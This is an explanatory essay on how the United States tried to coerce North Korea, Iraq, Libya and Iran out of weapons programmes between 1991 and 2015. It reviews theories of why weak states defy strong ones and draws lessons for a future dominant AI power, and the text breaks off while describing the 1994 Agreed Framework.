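# The United States and rogue states with weapons of mass destruction, 1991–2015: lessons for a dominant AI power

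## What was the situation after the Cold War, and why compare it with a lead in AI?

Between 1991 and 2015 the United States tried to make North Korea, Iraq, Libya and Iran give up weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical) or the programmes that could produce them. No other country came close to it in military strength during those years. It offered aid, cut off trade and carried out air strikes. It invaded Iraq and made deals with the other three. By 2015 North Korea had nuclear weapons, the governments of Iraq and Libya had fallen, and Iran had kept its nuclear programme but accepted limits on it.

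A dominant AI power is a state, coalition or AI system whose lead in AI makes it far stronger than all others. It might one day face weaker actors who can still do catastrophic harm, and it would then have to get them to comply. The United States found this surprisingly hard with rogue states after the Cold War.

### A world with one great power

After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the world became what political scientists call unipolar, meaning that one power was far stronger than any other. Nuno Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* shows how large the gap was. Nineteenth-century Britain wanted a navy as strong as the next two combined, whereas the US fleet came to outweigh the other seventeen ocean-going fleets together. Over a decade, the United States accounted for almost half of the world's defence spending. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fifth-largest army and more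 than 3,000 tanks, but the United States and its allies drove it out of Kuwait with only 148 Americans killed in combat.

Monteiro makes one exception for states with nuclear weapons, which might avoid defeat if the United States attacked them at home, even though none of them could compete with it globally. For a weak state on bad terms with Washington, this exception was the most relevant part of his argument.

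American politicians saw this early. In 1992 Les Aspin, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, wrote a speech for graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called *Three Propositions for a New Era Nuclear Policy*. In it he imagined a magic wand that could wipe out all nuclear weapons and the knowledge of how to make them. Aspin argued that the United States would have refused to wave it during the Cold War, because it needed nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet conventional forces, but would have waved it at once after 1991. Nuclear weapons still worked as an equalizer, but the United States had become, in his word, the "equalizee". He asked whether the war for Kuwait would have gone the same way if Saddam Hussein, the ruler of Iraq, had owned half a dozen usable nuclear weapons before 1990 and could have hit Tel Aviv or Riyadh, and answered, "The outcome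 may have been the same but I am not sure."

The Soviet collapse also changed the position of the weaker states. Moscow's clients lost a protector, which gave them more reason to want a weapon of their own, and they also lost a patron that might have stopped them from building one. An essay in the Hoover Digest, written around the start of 2001, counts Iraq and Libya among Moscow's Cold War proxies. It also includes Iran after the fall of the Shah, although Iran's clerics found Soviet atheism repellent, and says their hostility to the United States ran parallel to Moscow's aims. Aspin, by then Secretary of Defense, said in a December 1993 speech that whatever restraint Moscow had exercised over clients with nuclear ambitions, such as North Korea, was now "much diminished". The speech is reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Counterproliferation Initiative* (1993).

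The Hoover Digest essay describes China and Russia as sponsoring rogue states again by 2000, both for money and to counter American influence. It treats the isolation of these states in the early 1990s as the anomaly. "Unipolar" describes the balance of strength and does not imply that other countries left the United States unopposed.

### The label "rogue state"

American officials used "rogue states", a political term with no legal standing, for hostile weaker states that sought weapons of mass destruction. In *The Rise and Fall of the Rogue Doctrine* (MERIP, 1998), Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security studies, traces the idea to military planning. In November 1989, a week after the Berlin Wall fell, General Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, proposed that the armed forces stop planning for global war with the Soviet Union and plan for regional wars against rising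 Third World powers. President George H. W. Bush announced the new strategy on 2 August 1990, a few hours after Iraq began invading Kuwait. Many people took the speech as a response to the invasion, although the plan was months old.

The phrase "rogue states" came a little later. Aspin used it in his speech of December 1993. A month afterwards President Bill Clinton, in *Remarks to Future Leaders of Europe in Brussels* (1994), warned of missiles from "rogue states such as Iran and Libya". Anthony Lake, his national security adviser, then published an article that named five "recalcitrant and outlaw states": Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya. The White House's *National Security Strategy* (1995) described the communist threat as "gone" and mentioned rogue states in the first paragraph of its preface.

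Klare thinks the doctrine served the Pentagon, which needed an enemy to justify its budget. That is a fair account of a motive, but it doesn't show that officials made up the danger. After the 1991 war, the United States discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more extensive than it had known, as Aspin said in the speech that FAS reproduces.

The more damaging objection is that the label prejudges the case. American Foreign Relations' encyclopedia entry *Post–cold War Policy* gives four criteria for a rogue state: it pursued weapons of mass destruction, supported terrorism, severely abused its own citizens and stridently criticised the United States. The last is not obviously a danger. Nor did the criteria determine which states Washington called rogues. In the Wilson Center's *"Rogue States" Approach Is Counterproductive*, Robert Litwak, a former National Security Council official,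 observed that Cuba was included without developing such weapons, because Cuban-American voters mattered, while Syria and Pakistan were left out because Washington needed their help. Klare's own list includes Syria but not Cuba, and the political scientist Paul Hoyt names seven countries, including Sudan. In May 1998 India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, which put their nuclear programmes well ahead of those of any state that Washington called a rogue.

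Litwak also argues that the term "rogue state" limited policy. Once officials had branded a government an outlaw, they found it politically very hard to do anything except contain and isolate it, even where they wanted to talk. The State Department came to a similar view, and in June 2000 it replaced the term with "states of concern" for Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Bowen (2000), in *Rogue States*, welcomed the change as overdue. Meghan O'Sullivan (2000), in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, pointed out that the new name came without a new strategy. The old name soon returned under George W. Bush.

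So it is safest to treat "rogue state" as the name of a category in American policy. Calling a government a rogue state showed how Washington saw it, but did not establish whether the government was irrational, aggressive or mainly frightened.

### Threats and promises

The United States and these four states dealt with each other mostly through a few kinds of threat and promise.

Deterrence is the use of a threat to stop someone from acting. In the Cold War, as Aspin described it, the threat was retaliation so heavy that launching a nuclear attack would be suicide. He doubted that this would always work after the Cold War, because an adversary might not reason as Americans did and a terrorist group might be impossible to find.

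Compellence is the use of a threat to make someone act, for example to disarm, or to pay the rent by Friday or move out. Extortion is compellence for gain, in which the threatener demands a benefit for not doing harm, as when a gang charges a shopkeeper a weekly fee not to break the shop's windows. Carrying out such a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off too, as Jesse Clifton notes in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies worst-case outcomes of AI. The target therefore has reason to wonder whether the threat is a bluff.

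In 1996 William Perry, Aspin's successor as Secretary of Defense, accused the rogue states of wanting weapons to "blackmail world powers". This charge of extortion needs different evidence from the claim that the weapons would deter attackers.

A threat meant to compel also needs an assurance, which is a promise that whoever complies will not be punished or pressed further. For example, a library gives an assurance when it promises to waive the fines on overdue books returned this month. A borrower who expects to be fined anyway has little reason to return the book.

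A commitment problem arises when a deal would suit both sides but one of them will later have reason to break it. For example, if someone selling a bicycle by post to a stranger wants the money first, the stranger can see that the seller, once paid, will gain nothing by sending the bicycle.

Clifton gives an example, adapted from the political scientist Robert Powell, that shows the same thing between states. Two countries claim a territory worth *d* to each of them. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and each side would lose *c* by fighting, whoever won. Fighting is then worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If both accept the same estimate of *p*, they can draw lots at those odds instead. The draw is worth *pd* to the first and (1 − *p*)*d* to the second, so each avoids the loss from war. If the territory is worth 100, the first country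 has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and each side would lose 20 by fighting, then on average war is worth 50 to the first country and 10 to the second, while the draw is worth 70 and 30.

Both sides should prefer the draw to war. But if the stronger country loses the draw, it still has its army, and a war is still worth 50 to it, while honouring the result is worth nothing. The weaker country can work this out beforehand. It would also be tempted to fight if it lost, though war is worth only 10 to it. For this reason Clifton, following the political scientist James Fearon, treats the difficulty of making believable commitments as one of the two most plausible reasons why rational parties go to war. The other is private information, since each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has reason to misstate them. Disarmament makes the commitment problem worse, because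 the weaker side gives up the weapons that would have made attacking it more damaging to the attacker.

### The four states in outline

| State | Weapons or programme in 1991 | Main US tool | Position in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Plutonium programme; chemical weapons | Aid in return for a freeze, later sanctions | Nuclear-armed, with three tests behind it |
| Iraq | Chemical and biological weapons; secret nuclear programme | Sanctions and inspections, then invasion in 2003 | No active programme; new government since the invasion, at war with Islamic State |
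| Libya | Chemical weapons; small nuclear effort | Sanctions, then negotiated disarmament from 2003 | No nuclear programme; civil war after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 |
| Iran | Early, partly secret nuclear programme | Sanctions, then negotiation | No nuclear weapon; limits on enrichment under an agreement of July 2015 |

The second column relies on hindsight. At the time, American officials were often guessing, and sometimes guessed badly. They underestimated Iraq before 1991. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rehearsal for Crises to Come* (1994) could say only that North Korea "probably" had one or two bombs.

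The third column is also simplified, because American pressure on these states was not always about weapons. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 because Gaddafi refused to hand over two officials whom investigators linked to the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, according to MERIP. A tool used before a result also did not necessarily cause it. The Bush administration presented Libya's disarmament as a benefit of the Iraq war, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Regime Change 2.0*, but many critics have disputed that reading.

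### Why a lead in AI invites the comparison

Some people who build AI expect it to produce a gap in power at least as wide as the one after 1991. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI is likely to become the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. He suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, and he wants a coalition of democracies to hold the lead. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that this strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests. He reports that some of its supporters privately call it "hegemony".

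Clifton thinks there is probably no simple answer to whether such a lead would bring peace. A single dominant actor seems at first to make conflict less likely, at least once it has achieved dominance, but scholars of international relations have long argued over which distributions of power are safest. They have also disagreed about the United States. William Wohlforth wrote in 1999 that American dominance gave other states incentives to cooperate, while Monteiro's theory holds that unipolarity leads to wars between the dominant power and defiant minor ones.

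The years 1991–2015 are a test of Clifton's first thought, and they meet his proviso because the United States was already dominant when they began. But the test is small, with one dominant power and four opponents, and the sample is skewed towards difficult cases. It leaves out South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up their nuclear ambitions and relied on American protection during the Cold War, and were not later called rogue states. The four cases show how dominance fared against governments that had already chosen to resist, not how often dominance works in general.

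The comparison with AI holds only if one side is far stronger, the weaker side can do harm that the stronger side will not accept, and no higher authority exists to enforce agreements between them.

Amodei's comparison of Marines and swordsmen shows the disparity in strength but leaves out the harm the weaker side can do. Swordsmen cannot destroy the Marines' home cities, but a weak state with a nuclear weapon might. Aspin said that no country could any longer threaten the survival of the United States, but that one with a few bombs could do "enormous, unacceptable damage". The stronger side may be willing to suffer far less damage than it could survive, and its willingness is what matters here. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei worries that AI could help people make biological weapons that threaten millions, and he thinks attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in that field. If he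 is right, weaker actors would have a way to threaten a dominant AI power. If that power's AI could block every such attack, the resemblance to 1991–2015 would largely disappear.

No authority above the parties could make the United States keep a promise. The United Nations could impose sanctions on Iraq and Libya, but the United States had a veto in the Security Council, and no one was strong enough to coerce it. The weaker party to any deal had to rely on American goodwill or on whatever means of retaliation it kept. A dominant AI power would leave others in much the same position, unless it could bind itself in some way that states cannot. Clifton thinks AI systems may be able to do this, for instance by letting others verify how they work inside.

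## Why did weak states defy a far stronger one?

Much weaker states resisted about half of American attempts to coerce them between 1950 and 2011, according to Phil Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* (2015). Coercion here means threatening force, or using a limited amount of it, to make an opponent comply. Haun lists 30 crises in which the United States threatened or used force against a much weaker state. It chose outright war in seven and tried coercion in the other 23. About half of the failed attempts ended in war. Threats without any use of force failed more often, in 13 of 19 cases.

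Art and Cronin's *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003) collects studies of American threats against targets from North Korea to the Taliban. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro's *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) summarises the results for fifteen cases. None was a complete success, and failures outnumbered partial successes.

When threats failed, the United States could still get its way by force. By Haun's count, it achieved its main aims in twenty of the thirty crises, often by fighting for them. Both lists also leave out governments that gave way before any crisis began, so they probably make American power look less effective than it was. Other great powers have done no better at coercion. In *On Death Ground*, Haun (2010) found that it worked in just over half of the crises between great powers and weak states since the First World War. The United States' unusual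 strength therefore seems to have helped it very little in coercing weak states.

### Does a single great power bring peace?

According to one influential view, defiance should have become rare after 1991. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), the political scientist William Wohlforth argued that a unipolar world tends to be peaceful. Great powers had often fought over which of them should lead, but no rival was left to fight the United States for that position. The United States could also calm quarrels between other states, because everyone would know that the side it backed would win. Weaker states would side with Washington because they would lose too much by resisting.

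In *Unrest Assured* (2011/12), Monteiro agreed with Wohlforth that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one. But he thought Wohlforth had underrated the risk of war between that power and minor powers, which he defined as states too weak to deter it. The United States fought four such wars in twenty years: over Kuwait in 1991, over Kosovo in 1999, in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003.

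He compared how often great powers were at war in three periods. From 1816 to 1945 there were several great powers, and on average they spent 18 per cent of their years at war. From 1946 to 1989 there were two, and the average was 16 per cent. From 1990 to 2011 the United States was the only one, and it was at war in 13 of the 22 years, or 59 per cent.

Monteiro argues that weak states defied the United States because they had lost their protectors when the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia and China could not send enough force abroad to protect a weak state that had fallen out with the United States, and since nuclear weapons already kept them safe, they had little reason to try. The weak state also could not know what the United States would want from it a few years later. Monteiro calls this position "extreme self-help". Tariq Aziz, Iraq's foreign minister, described it after the war over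 Kuwait when he said, "We don't have a patron anymore."

Most governments in that position will give way, but Monteiro expects some to hold out, especially those with an old quarrel against a neighbour that the United States protects, because they dislike things as they are. They will strengthen their armies and, if they can, build nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. The United States will tell them to stop, since such weapons would end its ability to coerce them. Refusing and fighting would probably end in defeat, but agreeing would certainly mean giving up the weapons. Monteiro thinks preventive war is then likely, and he and Alexandre Debs later modelled when it would break out. Each such war also gives other unfriendly governments another reason to arm.

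In a review of the article, Wohlforth (2012) praised its reasoning but rejected its main claim. He wrote that the years since 1990 were the most peaceful on record, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of people killed or a person's chance of dying in a war. He called the 59 per cent "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". Those two wars soon became campaigns against insurgents, and these campaigns accounted for well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. A theory about relations between states does not obviously explain such campaigns. He also doubted that weak states had been much safer in earlier periods, because reliable protectors have always been hard to find.

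Monteiro's figures partly support this. Afghanistan alone accounts for 11 of the 13 years at war. His second measure counts each war only once, and unipolarity again has the highest rate, with 18 new wars for every hundred years of a great power's existence, compared with four when there were several great powers. But a world with six great powers adds six such years every calendar year, which makes its wars look rarer than they were. Counted in calendar years, a war involving a great power began about every four years between 1816 and 1945 (33 wars in 130 years) and every five and a half years under unipolarity (four in 22). Such wars were rarest during the Cold War, when one began about every fifteen years.

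Monteiro's figures cover only one country, 22 years and four wars, so a single different decision in Washington would have changed the result considerably. He says the period is too short to test his theory. But the figures do show that dominance did not keep the United States out of wars with weak states, which is enough to refute the idea that every state would submit to a dominant power.

The loss of a protector may explain why the defiant states in Monteiro's account continued their nuclear weapons programmes, but not why they began them. In a roundtable by Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015) on Monteiro's later book, Michael Beckley pointed out that no state had begun a new programme since 1991. All the defiant states had started theirs during the Cold War.

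It also leaves out the risk of seeking a weapon. A state without a protector has more reason to want one, but also more reason to fear an attack.

### What the weaker side has to weigh

Suppose the United States tells a weak government to give up a weapons programme. Complying would do the government 30 units of harm. It would suffer another 100 if the United States then made further demands, which it thinks is 25 per cent likely. If it refused, it would suffer 120 if the United States attacked, which it thinks is 50 per cent likely.

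The government's expected loss is 30 + (0.25 × 100) = 55 if it complies and 0.5 × 120 = 60 if it refuses, so it complies, but the difference is small.

Scholars' explanations of defiance differ mainly in which part of this sum they think is wrong. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain thinks weak states underestimate the chance of a serious attack. Haun thinks the loss from complying is often far greater than 30. Todd Sechser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, thinks refusing benefits them later. Cebul and his co-authors think that as the United States grows stronger, it becomes more likely both to attack and to make further demands.

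### Cheap threats

Chamberlain's book *Cheap Threats* (2016), whose argument Sechser sets out in the review *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, starts from the fact that war has become less of a burden for Americans. Since late in the Cold War, the United States has relied on volunteers, contractors, drones, precision bombing and allies, and has borrowed to pay for its wars instead of raising taxes. A threat is informative only if a bluffing state would hesitate to make it. When threats are easy to make, a half-hearted government will make them as readily as a determined one, and the target cannot tell which it faces.

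Chamberlain reports that American threats worked in six of eleven cases during the Cold War (55 per cent) and two of eight afterwards (25 per cent). Sechser notes that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance, and he disputes three of the Cold War successes.

Three of the Cold War successes are doubtful. The first is a nuclear threat that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly made to China in 1953, but there is no evidence that it reached Beijing. The second is the bombing of North Vietnam in 1972, after which Hanoi signed almost the same agreement it had accepted three months earlier. The third is Syria's withdrawal from Jordan in 1970, which Sechser attributes to broken-down tanks and fierce Jordanian resistance. Without these three cases, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 per cent, and the apparent decline after the Cold War disappears.

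Haun counts the Syrian withdrawal as a success for coercion. Because two specialists can read the same event in opposite ways, any success rate based on twenty or so cases, including Haun's "about half," needs a wide margin of error.

Chamberlain argues that opponents doubted the United States would fight, even though war required little sacrifice from it, because they doubted its staying power. In her account, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi both expected the Americans to "drop a few bombs and go home".

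Sechser takes this as evidence against her argument. Air strikes now required little sacrifice from the United States, but occupying a country still required much more, and opponents could see the difference. In 2011 President Barack Obama said publicly that he would not send ground troops to Libya, so Gaddafi didn't have to guess how determined the United States was.

The war over Kuwait is also hard to reconcile with Chamberlain's argument. By Haun's account, President George H. W. Bush doubled the American force in the region and sought Security Council authority for a coalition of 34 nations. That was about as much commitment as a threat can involve, and Saddam still did not leave Kuwait. Chamberlain may well be right about threats of a few air strikes, but the largest American threats failed too.

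### A reputation for giving in

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argued that weak states resist because a government that gives way once shows that others can push it around. He added that the stronger side could allow for this by asking for less or by offering something in return. But strong states tend to underestimate how much the target values its reputation, so they offer too little.

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a related problem as a game. A strong state demands a share of something a weaker state owns, and the weaker state either hands it over or fights. War harms both states, whoever wins. If the strong state knew exactly how much its opponent feared war, it would demand the most its opponent would give up peacefully, and no threat would ever fail. Greater strength would bring it larger concessions without changing how often its threats worked.

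In practice the strong state has to guess how much war would cost its opponent. Suppose war would cost a tough opponent *t*, a weak one a larger amount *w*, and the strong state *c*. The strong state can make a low demand that either kind of opponent would accept, or a high demand that only a weak one would. The high demand is better on average whenever the chance of facing a tough opponent is below (*w* − *t*) / (*w* + *c*).

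If *t* is 10, *w* is 20 and *c* is 20, that limit is 10/40, or 25 per cent. Now suppose the strong state becomes stronger, so that war costs its opponents twice as much (*t* = 20, *w* = 40) and itself half as much (*c* = 10). The limit rises to 20/50, or 40 per cent. If the strong state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its opponent is tough, it will now make the high demand, whereas before it would have made a safer one. It does better on average, but more of its threats fail.

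A state's success rate doesn't measure its power, because a cautious state that asks for very little will nearly always get it.

A weak state that expects to face a strong one again may refuse a demand it would otherwise accept, to build a reputation for toughness so that the strong state will ask for less next time.

Sechser's main example is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, several islands and a change to the border to protect Leningrad from a German attack. The Finns refused, and he invaded. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in little more than three months of fighting, and Finland gave up more land than Stalin had first asked for.

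This account of the strong state's behaviour is convincing, since power does tempt governments to ask for more. It is less convincing about why weak states refuse, because a reputation for toughness is worth having only if it reduces the demands. Iraq defied the United States repeatedly after 1990, but in 2003 President George W. Bush demanded that Saddam Hussein and his sons leave the country. Cebul and his co-authors offer a simpler explanation, that a government has nothing to gain by giving in to one demand if it expects more whatever it does.

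### Demands that no government could accept

Haun puts most of the blame on what strong states demand. A country that could win a war fairly easily won't settle for a small concession. But accepting a large enough demand would destroy the weak state or bring down its leaders, and no threat will persuade a government to agree to that while it can still resist. Haun means demands for a country's home territory, demands that its ruler step down, and public humiliations that might set off a coup or a revolt.

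In February 1991, just before the ground offensive in the war over Kuwait, Saddam Hussein accepted a Soviet plan that gave him 21 days to withdraw. Bush gave him 48 hours. To leave that quickly, the Iraqi army would have had to abandon its heavy weapons and prepared defences, and Saddam refused. He would have lost Kuwait under either deadline, but the longer one would have left him an army to protect him from his own people. The Shia and Kurds rose against him soon after the war, so he had reason to worry.

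Haun adds that American leaders sometimes hoped for a refusal. In January 1991 the White House feared that Saddam would comply at the last moment and stay in power with his best troops, the Republican Guard, unharmed. In Haun's view, George W. Bush took his demands to the United Nations in 2002 expecting Iraq to reject them, which would help justify a war he had already decided on. Of the twelve American attempts at coercion between the end of the Cold War and 2011, five ended with the United States abandoning coercion and taking what it wanted by force. At least some of these five are poor evidence that threats don't work, because American leaders weren't trying very hard to make them work.

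Kosovo is the most awkward case for Haun's argument, and he treats it as a severe test. In 1999 President Slobodan Milosevic gave up control of the Serbian province after 78 days of NATO bombing, although he could have gone on resisting. Haun argues that the economic damage outweighed the province's political value. That is plausible, but it means a government will sometimes give up home territory if keeping it does enough damage. His argument holds up better as a claim about rulers keeping power than about states keeping land, since the deal left Milosevic in office.

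### Threats and the promises that go with them

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that a threat works only when paired with an assurance that the target won't be punished if it complies. Cebul and colleagues argue that later scholars neglected this because the problem was hard to see during the Cold War. Each superpower mostly wanted to stop the other from doing something, and it kept its side of the bargain by leaving the other alone. After 1991 the United States wanted weaker states to change what they were doing, and they had to trust its word about how it would treat them afterward.

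If a country would easily win a war, people will believe its threats. But it would easily win next year's war too, so nothing stops it from making more demands after the weaker state gives in. Pauly calls this the "assurance dilemma" in *The Art of Coercion*.

The government in the earlier example was barely willing to comply, with an expected loss of 55 from complying and 60 from refusing. If the United States became much stronger, the government might think an attack was 80 per cent likely if it refused and further demands were 70 per cent likely if it complied. Its expected loss would then be 0.8 × 120 = 96 from refusing and 30 + (0.7 × 100) = 100 from complying. It would refuse the same demand, even though the threat was more believable.

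If a promise from the United States lowered the chance of further demands to 60 per cent, the government would lose 90 by complying and would give in. A stronger threat might also work, because the government would lose 120 by refusing if an attack became certain and nothing else changed. But once an attack is certain, extra strength only makes further demands more likely, and the government refuses again if the chance of those demands passes 90 per cent.

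I chose none of these numbers from history, of course, and other numbers would give other answers.

 Cebul and his co-authors leave open which effect is larger, and expect it to vary from one crisis to the next.

Their remedy is a reputation for restraint, a record of keeping agreements and not pressing those who have complied. Their example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and then tied Germany into a series of treaties. This reassured Germany's neighbours enough to delay an alliance between Russia and France for decades.

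Some Iraqi officials' statements fit the theory. In the 1990s Aziz complained to United Nations weapons inspectors that Iraq could move from 20 to 70 per cent compliance and still have no guarantee against another American attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis noted in 2003 that the Bush administration would not promise to leave Saddam in power if he disarmed. Gaddafi, by contrast, sought and received such promises before he gave up his programme that year. This evidence is suggestive, but a government with no intention of complying would also have reason to complain about the other side's bad faith.

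Beckley, in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, doubts that the problem is so severe. He argues that a dominant power with no rival has little at stake in quarrels with minor states, so its promise to leave them alone may be believable. This is a fair point about most small countries, but it would have been less reassuring to a government that Washington had singled out as a rogue.

### An experiment on American voters

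Cebul and colleagues tested their theory in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. If the United States refuses, China will harass American forces in the East China Sea.

The researchers randomly varied whether participants read that China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region, and whether they read that China had kept to an earlier agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands or had gone back to press Vietnam for more. Participants then judged how likely China was to carry out its threat, how likely it was to contest the American presence even after a concession, and how firmly the United States should resist.

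| What participants read | Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | Belief in China's assurance (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger side | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

The numbers are differences in average score. People believed China's threat more and its assurance less when China was stronger, as the theory predicts. A record of restraint made the assurance more believable without weakening the threat, and made people about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

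But in this scenario, greater Chinese power made people less willing to resist overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. The researchers point out that the typical participant saw only about a 50% chance that China would carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for the threat to become more believable. They suggest that more power might increase resistance when the threat is already almost certain to be carried out. The United States after 1991 may have been in that position, but the experiment did not test such a case.

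The effects are also modest. China's strength accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how far people trusted its assurance.

The participants were members of the public, who do not run foreign policy, and experienced leaders tend to think further ahead. The researchers argue that this makes their test harder to pass, because ordinary people should be more inclined to focus on the immediate threat and forget about later demands. They found similar results among the participants who most resembled policymakers.

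A larger problem is that the participants were citizens of a nuclear-armed superpower, giving advice about islands that another country administers. None of them risked being overthrown or killed if they got it wrong. They were also told about China's past restraint as a fact, whereas Saddam had to judge American intentions from years of sanctions, inspections and air strikes. The experiment shows that people can reason in the way the theory describes, but it is weak evidence about how dictators reason.

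### Survival or broken promises?

Haun's explanation and that of Cebul and his co-authors are the strongest of the four, and Kosovo is a good case for comparing them. Milosevic gave up territory that, by Haun's argument, he should have defended. By then he had some outside assurance about where the demands would stop. Monteiro describes a plan that Russia and the leading Western economies agreed in May 1999, which provided for United Nations peacekeepers and guaranteed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity. Russia, which Milosevic had counted on for support, then pressed him to accept terms. This seems to support the argument about assurances, but he also lost his only powerful supporter at about the same time, and the bombing was getting worse, so it is hard to say which changed his mind.

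Haun's explanation is enough on its own, however, to account for Saddam's rejection of the final American demand in 2003. Bush told him to leave Iraq, and no promise of future restraint could have made that attractive to a man who wanted to keep ruling it.

Haun separates the fear of a concession's immediate effects from the fear of what it might lead to later, and thinks the first explains more. Demands to disarm are harder to classify, because giving up a weapons programme rarely brings down a government immediately. A ruler who values the weapons as protection fears an attack that may come years later, when he no longer has them, so for him survival depends on whether the stronger side keeps its word.

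## What did concessions to North Korea achieve?

The United States relied on concessions more with North Korea than with any other rogue state. From 1994 Washington supplied fuel oil and food and promised two nuclear power stations, and for eight years North Korea's plutonium plants stood idle. The arrangement then collapsed, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006. Twenty years later it had about 60 warheads.

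### The crisis of 1993–94

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are the two materials that can fuel a nuclear bomb. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as its uranium fuel burns, and a chemical process called reprocessing extracts it from the used fuel. Most countries that make highly enriched uranium use centrifuges.

By the early 1990s North Korea had everything it needed to make plutonium for weapons. Siegfried Hecker, a nuclear scientist and former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, later visited its main nuclear site at Yongbyon several times. *Lessons Learned from the North Korean Nuclear Crises* (Hecker, 2010) describes a 5-megawatt reactor that had been running since 1986 and made about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. North Korea also had a reprocessing plant ready and was building two larger reactors, of 50 and 200 megawatts.

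North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union would not otherwise consider selling it power reactors. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). North Korea kept inspectors away from its new plants until 1992, around the time President George H. W. Bush withdrew American nuclear weapons from South Korea. The inspectors' measurements didn't match North Korea's declaration, and it had apparently extracted more plutonium than it admitted. The CIA thought it might have enough for one or two bombs, though Hecker cites estimates ranging from less than 2 kilograms to 10.

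The agency then asked for special inspections, as the Arms Control Association's *The Agreement that Wasn’t…. the 20th Anniversary of the Agreed Framework* (2014) recounts. In March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency referred the case to the United Nations Security Council, according to CSIS's *Living History with Ambassador Robert Gallucci*. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect and began talks with the United States, but the talks soon stalled.

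In the spring of 1994 North Korea shut down the small reactor and began removing its fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for five or six bombs, according to Sigal's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*. Inspectors had wanted to test selected rods to learn how long they had been in the reactor, which would help show whether North Korea had secretly removed an earlier load. North Korea made that impossible by unloading the rods without keeping track of their positions. A State Department brief of 19 May, among declassified Department of Defense papers, mentions press reports that Defense Secretary William Perry expected a crisis soon.

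President Clinton's administration considered destroying the complex with cruise missiles, but North Korea might have responded with a full-scale war. The Pentagon estimated that in the first three months of such a war, about 52,000 American service members would be killed or wounded and the South Korean armed forces would suffer 490,000 casualties (Don Oberdorfer, *The Two Koreas*, cited in iNFOnews, 2017). These figures leave out civilians, and North Korea had enough artillery near the border to devastate Seoul. In April 1994 South Korea's defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry, "If there is another war, the country will be totally wiped out" (National Security Archive, 2014).

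George H. W. Bush had faced the same choice before Clinton. His officials suspected that North Korea was negotiating in bad faith but still preferred talks, and even Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, rejected force, according to papers that the National Security Archive (2017) posted.

The United States had as great a military advantage in Korea as it had in the war over Kuwait, and North Korea had at most one or two untested nuclear bombs. But North Korea's conventional artillery was enough to make Washington hesitate to attack. North Korea therefore had a deterrent before it had a nuclear arsenal, which weakens its later claim that only nuclear weapons could keep it safe. However, its conventional forces were decaying, and it had reason to doubt that they would protect it forever.

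The crisis eased in June, when former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and negotiated a freeze with Kim Il Sung, the country's founder and ruler. Kim died the following month, and his son Kim Jong Il succeeded him.

### The terms of the Agreed Framework

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to shut down the small reactor and the reprocessing plant and to stop building the two larger reactors, with IAEA inspectors on site to check. It also agreed to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

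In return, North Korea would receive two light-water reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, gives 2003 as the target date for both. North Korea's own reactors ran on natural uranium, which it could supply itself, and were well suited to making plutonium for weapons. Light-water reactors are harder to misuse, and they need enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to import.

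Until the first light-water reactor was running, North Korea would get heavy fuel oil to replace the electricity it had given up. Deliveries were to begin within three months and reach 500,000 tonnes a year, according to Atomic Archive's text of the *Agreed Framework*. Most of that electricity had never been generated, because North Korea's two larger reactors were unfinished.

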